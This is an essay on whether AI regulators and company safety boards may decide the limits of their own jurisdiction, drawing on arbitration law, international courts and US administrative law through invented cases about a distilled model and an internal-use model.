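# Whether AI regulators and lab safety boards can determine the limits of their own jurisdiction

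## What it means for a body to decide the limits of its own remit

Courts, regulators, arbitration panels and company committees all have authority over some matters and not others. Lawyers call the matters that a body may deal with its jurisdiction. A plainer word is remit, which also fits a committee inside a company. When it is unclear whether a case falls within a body's remit, someone must decide, and often the body itself does. Legal writers call this power competence-competence, after the German *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. *The Principle of Compétence de la Compétence in International Adjudication* (Boisson de Chazournes, 2010) traces the dispute over it to the claims commissions that the United States and Great Britain set up under a treaty of 1794. The bodies that oversee artificial intelligence, including public regulators, safety boards inside AI companies, and outside boards that companies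 create, now face the same question of who decides the limits of their remit.

### Two invented cases

In the first case, a regulator enforces a law that applies to any AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations "and others of equivalent capability". AI laws already in force also use thresholds of this kind. A developer trained its model with 4×10^25 operations, 40 percent of the threshold, but the model learned from the outputs of a much larger one. This technique, called distillation, can pass on a good part of the larger model's skill with a fraction of the computation. The regulator has to work out whether the law applies to the distilled model.

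In the second case, an AI company has a safety board whose charter lets it review "major releases". The company finishes a model more powerful than anything it sells and keeps it for its own engineers, who use it all day to write code and run experiments. The board has to work out whether it may review this model.

Engineers might well describe both as frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable general AI models of their time. That does little to settle whether a body has jurisdiction over them, because each law or policy defines the term in its own way and a body must follow the wording of its own statute or charter.

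Whether the distilled model is dangerous or the internal model is safe to use is a question of merits, which a body decides once a case is within its remit. Questions of remit and merits can be hard to separate. To learn whether the distilled model has "equivalent capability", the regulator would run many of the same tests it would use to learn whether the model is dangerous. Mistelis (2005), in *Applicable laws and procedures in international commercial arbitration*, notes a similar overlap in arbitration and thinks it sensible to decide both questions together when they depend on the same issues. The distinction still matters because, Mistelis explains, courts will examine an arbitration panel's jurisdiction in full but will review its award on the merits only on narrow grounds of public policy, so a losing party does better to frame its complaint as one about remit.

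That tactic has limits. In a 1972 dispute between India and Pakistan over the powers of the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Court of Justice held that a body's competence depends on the character of the dispute, not on the defences a party chooses to raise, because otherwise the parties could control that competence themselves. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot take its model outside the law merely by arguing that the model is harmless.

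A jurisdictional fact is one that must be true before a body has any authority. The number of training operations is a jurisdictional fact, and nobody disputes it in the case of the distilled model. Equivalent capability is another, and engineers could argue over it for months. With the internal model, the board and the company agree on what the engineers are doing, but disagree over whether "release" means an offer to the public or any use in real work.

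Either body can over-claim, by treating a case as within its remit when it is outside, or under-claim, by treating a case as outside its remit when it is within. The regulator would over-claim if the distilled model lay outside the law and the regulator still issued a designation, a formal decision that a named company or model is subject to its rules. The board would under-claim if the internal model were a major release and the board let it proceed because it considered the model outside its remit. A body that accepts that a case is within its remit but chooses not to act is showing restraint, not under-claiming. The International Court of Justice held in the Northern Cameroons case in 1963 that it need not exercise its jurisdiction every time it has it. A regulator may likewise find that the law covers the distilled model and still decide that it has more urgent work.

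### Three powers under one name

Park (2007), in *The Arbitrator's Jurisdiction to Determine Jurisdiction*, describes competence-competence as "chameleon-like" and points out that a rule allowing arbitrators to decide on their own jurisdiction does not settle who makes the final decision. The term "competence-competence" conflates three powers.

One is the power to rule provisionally. The regulator finds that the law covers the distilled model and acts on that finding, but another body can later overturn it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, stated in 1928 that any body with jurisdictional powers may as a general rule determine their extent "in the first place". How much weight such a ruling carries depends on how the other body reviews it. On *de novo* review, the reviewer decides the question afresh. Under deference, the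 reviewer lets a reasonable answer stand even if it would have answered differently.

If a body has the final say over the limits of its own remit, no other body can overturn its decision. *Competence-Competence* (Jones 2009) reports that legal systems have almost never given arbitrators this power, because it would keep people with genuine objections out of court. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012) observes that judges, however, do have the final say over the limits of their own power in many jurisdictions.

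The power to change a remit is separate from the power to interpret it. If the regulator could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the law would cover the distilled model and no one would have to rule on equivalence. If the safety board could amend its charter to read "major releases and internal use", that would solve its problem too. German constitutional theory calls this power *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The German federation has it over its states, because the federal legislature can, within limits, amend the constitution's division of powers between them. In the European Union, the member states have kept it. Grimm (2009), in *Defending Sovereign Statehood Against Transforming the Union into a State*, sets out the German court's premise that the states decide which powers to transfer and the European institutions do not choose their own.

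In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* on the Treaty of Lisbon, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the German constitution forbids granting the European Union the competence to decide on its own competences. The court accepted that European institutions would tend to read their powers generously, and treated this as part of what Germany had agreed to. But it rejected an unlimited power to interpret the treaties without outside scrutiny, which it thought would lead towards a power to determine the treaties themselves. The required scrutiny could be narrow and reserved for exceptional cases.

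The same worry applies to much smaller bodies. If nobody can question how the safety board interprets "major release", the board could interpret the phrase to include the internal model, then a research paper, then a hiring plan. Its remit would then grow without anyone amending the charter.

### The puzzle of circularity

If the regulator studies the distilled model and concludes that the law does not cover it, then the regulator had no authority over the model, and apparently none to issue that conclusion either. Mistelis makes this point about arbitrators: if they find that no valid arbitration agreement exists, they also find that they had no basis for ruling on their own jurisdiction. If the regulator instead concludes that the law does cover the model, the ruling binds the developer only if the regulator has authority, which the developer denies. Mills raises this second problem in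 *Arbitral Jurisdiction*, and adds that a tribunal plainly cannot confer authority on itself.

The standard reply is that whoever created the body gave it two separate powers, one to decide a class of cases and another to decide whether a given case belongs to that class. Jones concedes that the circle would be real if arbitrators drew both powers from the agreement whose validity the parties dispute, but says their power to rule on jurisdiction comes from the arbitration law of the country where they sit. The legal scholar Ibrahim Shihata, whose 1965 book Boisson de Chazournes discusses, called this power "pre-preliminary". It arises once someone brings a case, and a court exercises it even when it turns out to have no jurisdiction over the substance. A regulator that decides the distilled model is outside its remit has therefore properly used its power to rule on jurisdiction to find that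 it has no power over the model. According to Trans-Lex, an online commentary on transnational commercial law, it is "neither illogical nor unlawful" for arbitrators to hold invalid the agreement on which their own power rests.

Mistelis nonetheless calls the doctrine "a legal fiction". That seems too strong where a legislature has written down the second grant, which is then as real as any other. The label fits better where a body assumed the power without a written grant, as arbitrators traditionally did. The International Court of Justice considered this possibility in *Nottebohm* (1953). Its statute expressly let it settle disputes about its jurisdiction, but the Court said general international law would have been enough. It added that the principle has "particular force" for a standing institution, as opposed to a panel the parties assemble for one dispute. Boisson de Chazournes finds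 that distinction "enigmatic and abstract", and would extend the principle to judicial, arbitral and quasi-judicial bodies.

A regulator set up by statute seems similar enough to these bodies for the same argument to apply. The argument may not extend to a company safety board, which does not usually settle disputes between parties. If the board's charter does not say whether it can decide the limits of its own remit, the company that wrote the charter can answer that it never gave the board that power.

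The reply also works better for some of the three powers than for others. It works easily for provisional rulings, because the creator need only tell the body to give a first answer in doubtful cases, and another body can correct that answer if it is wrong. Jones stresses that the creator also has a practical reason to do this, since without such a power anyone could stall the proceedings simply by disputing the body's authority.

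The logic holds for final rulings, but making them final weakens the limits on the regulator. Mills argues that a tribunal's own decision cannot settle its jurisdiction definitively, because the decision's authority depends on whether the tribunal had jurisdiction. That follows if the decision draws its force from the disputed remit, but not if a legislature has separately provided that the regulator's answer binds everyone, right or wrong. Jones describes an exception in arbitration with the same structure, in which parties already disputing jurisdiction make a new agreement that lets the arbitrators settle that dispute for good. If the parties only agree in advance that the arbitrators' word will be final, a court can still ask what they meant to hand over, so the second grant of authority has limits too. A limit that only the regulator can interpret does little to restrain it. The developer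 could no longer enforce the words "of equivalent capability", even though they would remain in the statute.

The reply fails for a power to change the remit, because ruling on a boundary presupposes that someone else drew it. A legislature could let the regulator move the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and whether a new figure fell within that range would again be an ordinary question of remit. If the legislature set no range, there would be no boundary to rule on. The body's creator may also lack the right to give away so much power, which was the Federal Constitutional Court's objection in the German case.

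### Judging one's own cause

A separate grant answers the objection from logic but not the objection from interest, which lawyers express in the maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* (no one should be judge in their own cause). Vermeule traces the maxim from the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian to *Bonham's Case* of 1610, in which the English judge Edward Coke objected that a college of physicians with powers to punish unlicensed doctors was acting as judge, minister and party at once. Thomas Hobbes gave the usual reason for the maxim, that people act for their own benefit and so are unfit to arbitrate their own disputes.

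A conflict of this kind is usually an accident, and replacing the judge cures it. In 1852, for example, the House of Lords held that Lord Chancellor Cottenham should not have heard a canal company's case because he owned shares in the company. A judge without shares could have heard it. But a regulator's stake in its own remit belongs to the institution, so replacing an official does not remove it. If the law covers the distilled model, the regulator gains power over the developer and perhaps over every developer that uses distillation. A new official in charge of the file would work for the same regulator and face the same temptation. A wrong ruling on remit also has wider effects than a wrong ruling on whether one model is dangerous, because it can open or close a whole class of cases. The interest can also favour a narrow remit. Members of a company safety board who depend on the company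 for their positions, for instance, may prefer to read "major releases" narrowly.

Vermeule thinks the maxim a "misleading half-truth". At its core, it forbids a judge to hear a case to which he is a party, and an official's share in the power of a whole institution is a much weaker interest than a party's interest in his own case. His more serious objection is that someone must make the final decision. The American judge Joseph Story made this point in 1816, when critics complained that federal courts would be judging their own power over the states. He argued that if the federal courts did not make the final decision, the state courts would be judging their own power instead. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron later argued more generally that, unless appeals go on for ever, some institution will end up ruling on whether its own view is acceptable.

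Letting each institution decide for itself does not help either, because it "puts several foxes in charge of several henhouses", as Vermeule puts it. Something close to this exists in Europe, where the Union's Court of Justice and the German constitutional court both claim the last word on the limits of the Union's powers. Beck (2011), in *The Lisbon Judgment*, sees no formal solution and credits the two courts' restraint towards each other with preventing a crisis.

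So the maxim alone cannot show that a regulator or a safety board should never rule on its own remit. It gives a reason to look for someone with less at stake, and Vermeule would then ask how much the change would reduce expertise, independence and willingness to act.

There are four views on how to strike that balance. Under the first, the body rules first so that work can proceed, and a court can correct it later. Under the second, the body's own ruling stands, because the body knows the subject best or because its creator meant it to have the last word. Under the third, an independent court decides the question afresh, on the ground that limits mean little if the body they bind can interpret them. Under the fourth, lawmakers or company founders set the boundary in advance, in terms clear enough to leave little to decide.

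## The view that the body should rule first and a court review it later

Companies that trade across borders often agree in their contracts to take disputes to private arbitrators instead of a national court. The arbitrators have authority only because the parties agreed to it. A party that wants to avoid arbitration can deny that it ever agreed, or claim that the agreement does not cover the dispute. Arbitration lawyers have spent decades working out who should rule on these objections. Most countries let the arbitrators rule first and a court correct them, but they differ on when the court may step in and how much of the question it may reopen.

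### Article 16 of the Model Law

The Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which countries can enact as their own statute, is an influential template for these rules. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted it in 1985 and amended it in 2006 (UNCITRAL, 2008). Article 16 covers a tribunal's power to rule on its own jurisdiction.

Suppose a Danish manufacturer sells turbines to a Chilean power company under a contract with an arbitration clause. The power company doesn't pay, and the manufacturer starts an arbitration. The power company replies that it never agreed to arbitrate, because the manager who signed the contract had no authority to sign it.

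Article 16 lets the tribunal rule on this objection itself. It also treats the arbitration clause as an agreement separate from the rest of the contract, a doctrine called separability. Without it, a tribunal that found the contract void would also invalidate the clause that gave it authority to make that finding. Jones gives an English example from 1993, *Harbour v Kansa*, in which the Court of Appeal held that an arbitration clause could survive even if the contract was illegal from the start, because the alleged illegality had nothing to do with the clause. Separability does less to answer the power company's objection, since a manager with no authority to sign the contract may have had none to sign the clause either, so the tribunal would have to examine what the manager was allowed to do.

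The power company must object no later than in its statement of defence, its formal written answer to the claim. It can do so even if it helped choose the arbitrators. If its objection is instead that the tribunal is considering matters outside the agreement, it must object as soon as those matters come up. The tribunal can accept a late objection if it thinks the delay was justified. These deadlines make it harder for a party to stay silent, wait for the result and object only if it loses.

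The tribunal can then rule on the objection at once or save its answer for the final award. If it rules at once that it has jurisdiction, either party has 30 days to ask a court to decide the question, and the court's decision cannot be appealed. In the meantime the tribunal may continue and issue its award. UNCITRAL's secretariat explains that early access to a court avoids wasting time and money on an arbitration that should not be happening. The short deadline, the lack of an appeal and the tribunal's freedom to continue make that access less useful to a party that only wants delay.

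If the tribunal rules on its jurisdiction only in the final award, the power company must wait until then to ask a court to set the award aside or to resist the manufacturer's attempt to enforce it. The tribunal therefore has considerable control over when a court first considers the question. Jones reports the criticism that this makes the Model Law less of a compromise between early and late review than it first appears.

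Article 16 also does more to correct over-claiming of jurisdiction than under-claiming. If the tribunal rules that it has no jurisdiction, the manufacturer gets no matching 30-day route to court, and Article 5 bars courts from intervening in matters the Model Law governs unless the Model Law provides for it. English law is broader. Section 67 of the Arbitration Act 1996, *Challenging the award*, lets a party challenge any award on the tribunal's jurisdiction, which would include one that declines it.

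### How long courts must wait

The power company might go to a court before the tribunal has ruled, or before a tribunal exists. Gaillard and Banifatemi (2008), in *Negative Effect of Competence-Competence*, distinguish two effects of the principle that arbitrators may judge their own jurisdiction. The positive effect is that the tribunal may rule on the objection and continue with the case. The negative effect is that courts must wait until the tribunal has ruled, which makes the arbitrators "the first (as opposed to the sole) judges" of their jurisdiction. Most countries accept the positive effect, but the negative effect is much more controversial.

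France has gone furthest in accepting this view. Under Article 1448 of its Code of Civil Procedure, a court must decline to hear a dispute that falls under an arbitration agreement. The only exception is where no tribunal is yet in place and the agreement is manifestly void or manifestly inapplicable, and French judges read "manifestly" narrowly. Once a tribunal exists, that exception no longer applies, and Article 1465 gives the tribunal the exclusive power to rule on objections to its jurisdiction. Le and Nguyen (2025), in *Competence to Rule on Arbitral Jurisdiction*, illustrate this with the *Coprodag* case, in which a lower court held an arbitration agreement void although one party had already begun an arbitration. France's highest civil court reversed that decision in 1995, holding that a tribunal already in place must be the first to decide even whether an agreement is patently void,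 and that a court could consider the question only after the award.

Switzerland's Federal Tribunal adopted a similar rule in 1996 for arbitrations held in Switzerland. A Swiss court must send the parties to arbitration unless a summary examination shows that the agreement is invalid.

The Model Law is less clear. Article 8 requires a court to refer the parties to arbitration unless it finds the agreement "null and void, inoperative or incapable of being performed", but does not specify how closely the court should examine the agreement. During the drafting, most delegates rejected a proposal to add the word "manifestly". The drafters also rejected an article that would have let a court decide on the tribunal's jurisdiction at any time before the award. Le and Nguyen describe a long dispute among scholars over which rejection matters more. They conclude that courts may examine the agreement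 in full, which seems the more natural reading of the text. The drawback is that a court and a tribunal can consider the same question at the same time and reach different answers.

In England, section 32 of the 1996 Act lets a court decide early whether a tribunal has jurisdiction only if all the parties agree in writing or the tribunal gives permission. Jones found that judges still treated the tribunal's priority as optional. In 2005, for example, a judge saw no support for the idea that a court must always wait for the tribunal to decide first. Under the *Arbitration Act 2025*, the tribunal's permission is now enough by itself. Previously, the court also had to be satisfied that an early decision would save substantial costs and that there was good reason for it. The 2025 Act also stops a party from using section 32 to reopen a question the tribunal has already ruled on. The party must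 challenge the award instead.

Jones places the United States at the opposite end of the range from France. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, U.S. courts may review the validity of an arbitration agreement without waiting for the arbitrators to rule.

Germany once let parties give arbitrators more power than any of these systems does. Parties could add a *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* clause to their contract, which gave the tribunal the exclusive and final power to decide its own jurisdiction. Le and Nguyen report that the practice largely ended after Germany adopted the Model Law in 1998, and that German courts have since made the final decision on jurisdiction.

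### Stalling, fees and the later court

The strongest argument for letting the arbitrators rule first is that a party could otherwise stall. Denying the arbitrators' authority is easy, and if the tribunal had to suspend its work each time, the power company could keep its money until the courts rejected a hopeless objection. Gaillard and Banifatemi add that, in countries where a single court supervises arbitration, court review after the award can go to that court instead of being spread among whichever courts the parties choose.

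Late review can also be expensive, because if the power company never agreed to arbitrate, it may pay for a whole arbitration before a court says so. Fouchard, Gaillard and Savage, whose treatise on arbitration Le and Nguyen cite, judge the risk of bad-faith delay "considerably greater" than the risk that arbitrators wrongly keep a case. Jones also prefers the French approach, partly because a party acting in bad faith has less to gain from a challenge once the tribunal has made its award. These writers all work in arbitration, and whether they are right depends on how often tribunals misjudge their own jurisdiction.

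Suppose that 100 parties object to a tribunal's jurisdiction and 20 of them are right. If courts had to rule first, all 100 cases would have to wait. If tribunals rule first and wrongly reject 5 of the 20 sound objections, 5 parties go through a needless arbitration. Letting tribunals rule first is then better as long as one needless arbitration does less harm than 20 delays. If tribunals wrongly rejected all 20 sound objections, that threshold would fall to 5 delays, and the argument would be much weaker. The argument would be stronger if more parties raised weak objections to get an automatic pause.

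Arbitrators have a financial reason to uphold their own jurisdiction even when they lack it. The parties pay them to hear cases, and an arbitrator who declines jurisdiction ends the case early and may lose the remaining fees. The Model Law requires arbitrators to disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, and the 2025 Act puts a similar duty in English statute. These protections do little here because a replacement arbitrator would have the same interest in fees, just as a new official would share the regulator's interest in its own remit. Arbitrators whose awards courts often set aside could lose future appointments, which may weaken the incentive but does not remove it.

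Supporters of the rule reply that the arbitrators' answer is only provisional. A court with no fees at stake can correct it later, and a court in another country can refuse to enforce the award. The strength of this reply depends on how thoroughly courts review the arbitrators' answer, and England has been narrowing its courts' review.

Schjødt's *The Arbitration Act 2025*, a law firm's guide, explains that English courts used to give challengers a full rehearing even where the tribunal had already held a full hearing on its jurisdiction. Howard Kennedy's *Reforming Section 67*, a note from another firm, links the practice to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Dallah*. A party could see which arguments failed before the tribunal and bring better ones to court. According to Edwin Coe's *Arbitration Reformed*, the Law Commission, which proposes reforms to the law of England and Wales, thought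 a full rehearing heavily favoured the challenger. It also saw that each side's position assumed its own conclusion. The challenger says it never agreed to arbitrate, so the tribunal's ruling counts for nothing, while its opponent says they did agree, so the ruling should bind them both.

The 2025 Act, which applies to arbitrations begun on or after 1 August 2025, allows new rules of court to limit the rehearing when a party that took part in the arbitration challenges a point on which the tribunal has already ruled. Under such rules, that party could raise new grounds or new evidence in court only if it could not have produced them earlier with reasonable diligence, and the court would not rehear evidence that the tribunal had heard. The court could depart from any of these limits in the interests of justice.

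Howard Kennedy goes too far in treating the Act as reversing *Dallah*, because the Act only allows rules of court to impose the limits. In June 2025 the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025), which writes those rules, noted them as possible further work and left the Ministry of Justice to advise whether they were needed. After the Act took effect, Mondaq's *The English Arbitration Act 2025 Is Now In Force* said the rules were still expected "in due course".

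Such limits would weaken the reply more on questions of fact than on questions of law. If the Danish and Chilean companies disagree about what their arbitration clause covers, a court can read the clause as well as the tribunal did. But whether a director told the manager to sign may depend on which witness to believe, and a court working from a transcript cannot watch the witnesses. It might lean on the tribunal's impression of them, and would struggle to notice if the tribunal's interest in keeping the case had affected that impression.

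Still, nothing in the Act tells a court to accept the tribunal's conclusion. The power company could also stay away from the arbitration and keep its right to a full rehearing, though the tribunal would then hear only the manufacturer's side. In a further change that favours the tribunal, the Act requires a court that finds a fault to send the award back for the tribunal to reconsider, unless the court is satisfied that this would be inappropriate. That should make little difference where no arbitration agreement ever existed, because no tribunal would have authority to reconsider anything. In a dispute about the exact scope of an agreement, it could give the arbitrators a second chance to define their own remit.

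### Four choices for a regulator

Arbitration laws differ on four questions: who rules first, who rules last, how closely the reviewer examines the first ruling, and what binds the parties until the review is finished. A legislature that creates an AI regulator has to answer the same questions. The hard case for the hypothetical regulator is a distilled model, which falls below the computing threshold but may be "of equivalent capability".

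The regulator seems the natural body to rule first, since it would run capability tests on the model anyway. The legislature must still decide whether the developer can go to court before the tests are finished. Under a rule like the French one, a court would refuse to hear the developer at that stage unless the law manifestly did not apply, for instance because the model was a small weather-forecasting program. Under a rule like the American one, the developer could go to court as soon as the regulator's first letter arrived. A useful middle course, based on English law, would be for the regulator and the developer to agree to ask a court at the start what "equivalent capability" means, and in particular whether a model must match larger ones at every task or only at dangerous ones. That could save months of irrelevant testing.

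A court would then have the final say, but mostly on decisions in which the regulator claimed jurisdiction. The developer has good reason to challenge a finding that the law covers the distilled model, but no reason to challenge a finding that it doesn't, and nobody else took part in the case. In arbitration, a claimant disappointed by such a finding can at least take the original dispute to an ordinary court. If a legislature copied Article 16, courts would rarely correct a regulator that wrongly found it lacked jurisdiction.

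Review of a finding that the law does not apply matters more for a regulator than for arbitrators. Fees tempt arbitrators to take too many cases, and Article 16 provides a check on that mistake. A regulator may be tempted to take too few if it is short of staff or wants to avoid a fight with a large company. The legislature could let another public agency or a rival developer challenge such a finding, although this would bring more litigation.

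How closely the court reviews the regulator's decision could depend on the question. The court can decide for itself what "equivalent capability" means, as it would with any other phrase in a statute. Whether this model has that capability depends on test results, and for that question the English limits on new evidence have some appeal. If the developer could not hold back its own results for use in court, it would have a strong reason to give them to the regulator during the investigation, when they would be most useful.

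But when a company challenges an arbitration award, its opponent in the arbitration usually defends the award, whereas a regulator challenged by a developer defends its own ruling, using evidence from tests that it chose. Limits on new evidence would then protect a record that one of the litigants had made. They would be fairer if they applied only where the developer had seen the regulator's tests and had a proper chance to answer them with its own.

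The hardest choice may be deciding what binds the parties while they wait for the court. When a tribunal carries on during a court challenge, the main risk is wasted time and money. A regulator that only requests documents and runs tests during a challenge would risk a similar kind of loss. But an order not to release the model could do far more damage if the law turns out not to apply.

The Model Law has separate rules for temporary orders of this kind. A party that wants the tribunal to preserve the existing situation must normally show that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not adequately repair and that substantially outweighs the harm to the other side. It must also show a reasonable possibility of winning. Before hearing the other side, the tribunal can make only a preliminary order, which expires after 20 days. If the tribunal later decides that a temporary order was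 unjustified, the party that requested the order is liable for the resulting costs and damages.

Most of this would carry over to the regulator. It could keep investigating during the challenge but would have to meet a test like the Model Law's before delaying a release. The test would be easier to meet if the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. It would be harder if the developer kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it later. The legislature might also make the regulator pay for delays that turn out to be unjustified, although a regulator with a small budget might then be too cautious to order any. If the court takes a year to decide and the developer replaces its models every few months, the temporary order will settle most of the dispute.

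## The view that the body's own ruling should stand

A body's ruling on its own remit is legally provisional, but it stands in practice if a court reviews it too late to matter. Some lawyers argue that the ruling should also stand in law, or at least that courts should rarely overturn it. For international courts, they point out that no higher body exists to correct the ruling. National regulators do have courts above them, but these lawyers argue that a regulator knows its subject better than a judge does.

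### Courts with no court above them

The argument that no higher body exists goes back to the case of the *Betsey*, an American merchant ship that the British seized in the 1790s. The treaty of 1794 sent claims over such seizures to a commission of five, with two members from each side and a fifth chosen by lot. Britain's highest court for captured ships had already ruled on the *Betsey*, and the British commissioners said the commission could not reopen the case. They also denied that the commission could decide whether it had that power, and they stayed away from its meetings. Their absence stopped its work, because the treaty required at least one commissioner from each side to be present.

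Boisson de Chazournes recounts that both American commissioners wrote opinions defending the commission's right to decide its own jurisdiction. Lord Loughborough, Britain's Lord Chancellor, agreed that the commissioners "must necessarily decide upon cases being within or without their competency". If the commission could not decide this, either government could block any claim by disputing jurisdiction. A British court could have decided it, but the merchants had gone to the commission because British courts had failed them.

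The *Betsey* was a weaker precedent than it looks, because when the same question came up over another ship, the *Sally*, the commissioners settled it among themselves and gave no judgment. Lawyers often treat the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 as the turning point instead. The United States claimed compensation from Britain for the damage done by Confederate warships built in British yards, and for indirect losses such as the cost of a longer war. Britain replied that the arbitrators had no power over the indirect losses. The arbitrators avoided the question by declaring that international law gave no ground for compensating such losses, whoever had the power to decide. Shihata, whose book Boisson de Chazournes follows here, concluded that the case created no clear rule, because the declaration needed the assent of both governments to bind them. Later commissions were bolder, and in 1903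 one that heard American claims against Venezuela called itself "the sole judge of its jurisdiction".

States eventually wrote the rule down for their permanent courts. Under Article 36(6) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which repeats a provision in its predecessor's statute, the Court settles any dispute over whether it has jurisdiction. Guatemala tried to narrow that provision in the *Nottebohm Case (Liechtenstein v. Guatemala)* (1953). It had accepted the Court's jurisdiction for five years from January 1947. Liechtenstein sued in December 1951, less than six weeks before the acceptance expired, alleging that Guatemala had unlawfully detained and expelled a Liechtenstein national, Friedrich Nottebohm, and taken his property. Guatemala answered that the Court had lost all power over it when the five years ended. It also argued that the Court could not rule on this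 objection, because Article 36(6) covered only disputes over whether a claim belonged to one of four categories listed earlier in the article.

The judges found nothing in the wording to support such a narrow reading. They pointed out that Guatemala had joined a convention recognising that arbitrators may decide on their own jurisdiction, and that the Court had already ruled on wider objections in 1949. They also cited the *Alabama* case as the start of general agreement on the principle, which gives that case more weight than Shihata would. The International Court of Justice's *Nottebohm Case (Preliminary Objection)*, a short summary of the judgment, records that the Court unanimously rejected Guatemala's objection and held that the expiry did not affect a case already filed. A state could therefore leave the Court's jurisdiction only for future cases.

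The argument shows that someone had to decide and that the Court was the only candidate, but it gives no reason to think the Court's answer more likely to be right. States also chose not to have a higher body. In the dispute between India and Pakistan over the aviation council, a treaty allowed appeals from the council to the International Court. States could put another court above the International Court, but that court would then have the final word on its own limits.

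Duško Tadić was the first defendant before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations Security Council created in 1993. He argued that the Council had no power to create a criminal court, so the tribunal had no authority over anyone. The trial judges refused to consider this argument, reasoning that the Council had told them to try war crimes and had not asked them to review its decisions.

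The appeal judges disagreed in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They held that jurisdiction means a legitimate power to decide, which a tribunal without a lawful origin would not have. A national court may be able to leave the question of whether it was lawfully created to another court in the same system. International law has no such division of labour, so each tribunal must settle the question for itself unless its founding document says otherwise. The judges accepted that they had no general power to review the Council's decisions. They claimed only an incidental power, which they thought every court has, to examine the Council's resolution as far as needed to decide whether they could try Tadić.

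The judges then held that the Council had acted lawfully. The United Nations Charter lets the Council respond to a threat to peace with measures that do not involve armed force, and gives examples such as trade sanctions and breaking diplomatic relations. The judges observed that none of these examples resembled a court, but they read the list as allowing other measures.

Judge Li Haopei agreed that the appeal on this point should fail, but disagreed with the reasoning. In a separate opinion published with the decision (ICTY, 1995), he argued that a tribunal's power to determine its own jurisdiction does not include a power to judge the resolution that created it. He thought that how to respond to a threat to peace was a political question, which judges trained only in law were badly placed to answer.

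Judge Li's approach would have left Tadić with nobody to hear his objection. The majority heard it, but their tribunal would have had no authority to continue if he had won, so their ruling is weak evidence that the tribunal lawfully existed. Their reading of the Charter may well be correct, and anyone can check it against the text.

### Deadlines for mobile phone masts

Supporters of a national regulator have to explain why a court that could decide the question itself should defer to the regulator's ruling. They usually cite the regulator's expertise, and the most thorough judicial debate about that argument concerned permits for mobile phone masts in Texas.

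Phone companies in the United States need approval from local authorities for their masts. A 1996 law required those authorities to decide "within a reasonable period of time". An industry group complained of long delays in 2008, and the following year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecommunications regulator, ruled on what the phrase meant. It presumed that 90 days was reasonable for adding an antenna to an existing mast and 150 days for any other application, but a local authority could show that a particular case needed longer.

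The cities of Arlington and San Antonio argued that the FCC had no authority to interpret this provision. They relied on two other parts of the law. One preserved local power over masts, subject to a short list of limits, and the other let a company with a complaint sue in court. The cities inferred that Congress wanted judges, not the FCC, to decide what was reasonable.

American courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine from 1984 until the Supreme Court abandoned it in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Under that doctrine, courts applied a statute if it was clear. If it was ambiguous, they accepted the regulator's interpretation if it was permissible. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), a case involving the Federal Communications Commission, the Supreme Court considered whether courts should show the same deference when a regulator interprets the limits of its own authority. Five of the nine justices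 answered yes in an opinion by Antonin Scalia, and a sixth, Stephen Breyer, agreed that the FCC should win.

Scalia called the distinction between jurisdictional questions and other questions about a regulator's statute "a mirage". He imagined a law written in two ways. One version gives an agency "jurisdiction" to stop common carriers (companies that must serve the public) from imposing unreasonable conditions on access to their facilities. The other bans such conditions directly and lets the agency make rules to enforce the ban. Under either version, the agency declares that internet providers are common carriers and that charging more than $25 a month is unreasonable. On the cities' theory, Scalia argued, a court would decide afresh whether the agency could do this under the first version but defer to the agency under the second. Yet in both cases the court would be deciding whether the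 statute allows the agency to regulate internet providers and cap their prices.

He thought lawyers had wrongly carried the distinction over from courts to agencies. A court that has jurisdiction but misreads the law still gives a binding judgment, so it matters whether the mistake was about jurisdiction or the merits. An agency has only the powers Congress gave it, and any misreading of its statute takes it outside them. If courts reviewed jurisdictional questions afresh, challengers would call every question jurisdictional, and judges would make policy choices Congress had left to agencies.

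Scalia denied that this left agencies to police their own power, because courts would still enforce every clear limit in a statute. Two of the precedents he cited support him. The Supreme Court applied the *Chevron* framework when the drug regulator claimed authority over tobacco and when the FCC claimed it could exempt long-distance phone companies from filing their rates, and it ruled against the regulator both times. Deference therefore does not make an agency's ruling final, because a court can still reject an answer that the statute does not permit.

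Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with two other justices, argued that courts defer to an agency only because Congress has given it power to interpret a provision, so a court must first decide for itself whether Congress did. He did not defend the distinction that Scalia attacked. A general power to make rules under a statute may not cover every part of it. In a 2006 case, for example, the attorney general claimed deference for a rule against prescribing drugs for assisted suicide. He could make some rules under the drugs law, but the Court decided for itself that this rule fell outside that power and gave his interpretation no deference. Roberts also noted that Congress often divides authority over a statute among several agencies. The 2010 financial reform law let at least eight agencies make rules.

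The opinions disagree less than their tone suggests. The UC Davis School of Law's *Supreme Court’s Ruling in Arlington v. FCC Highlights Debate Over the Meaning* remarks that it takes close inspection to find the difference between them. Scalia accepted that Congress must have given the agency the power to interpret the statute, but thought a general power to make rules was enough to show this. Roberts wanted a court to check whether that power covered the particular provision. Breyer agreed with Scalia that the distinction between jurisdictional and other questions is a mirage, and with Roberts that judges must decide independently whether Congress delegated the power. He would consider several factors, including the agency's expertise and how technical the question was, and on those factors he sided with the FCC.

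*Deference on Jurisdictional Questions*, a post on the Canadian blog Administrative Law Matters, judged the majority "absolutely right". That seems fair on the point about labels, since almost any dispute about a statute's wording can become one about jurisdiction. But Roberts asked a different question, one that courts could answer. As he pointed out, the FCC itself had discussed its authority over the provision separately from what the deadlines should be.

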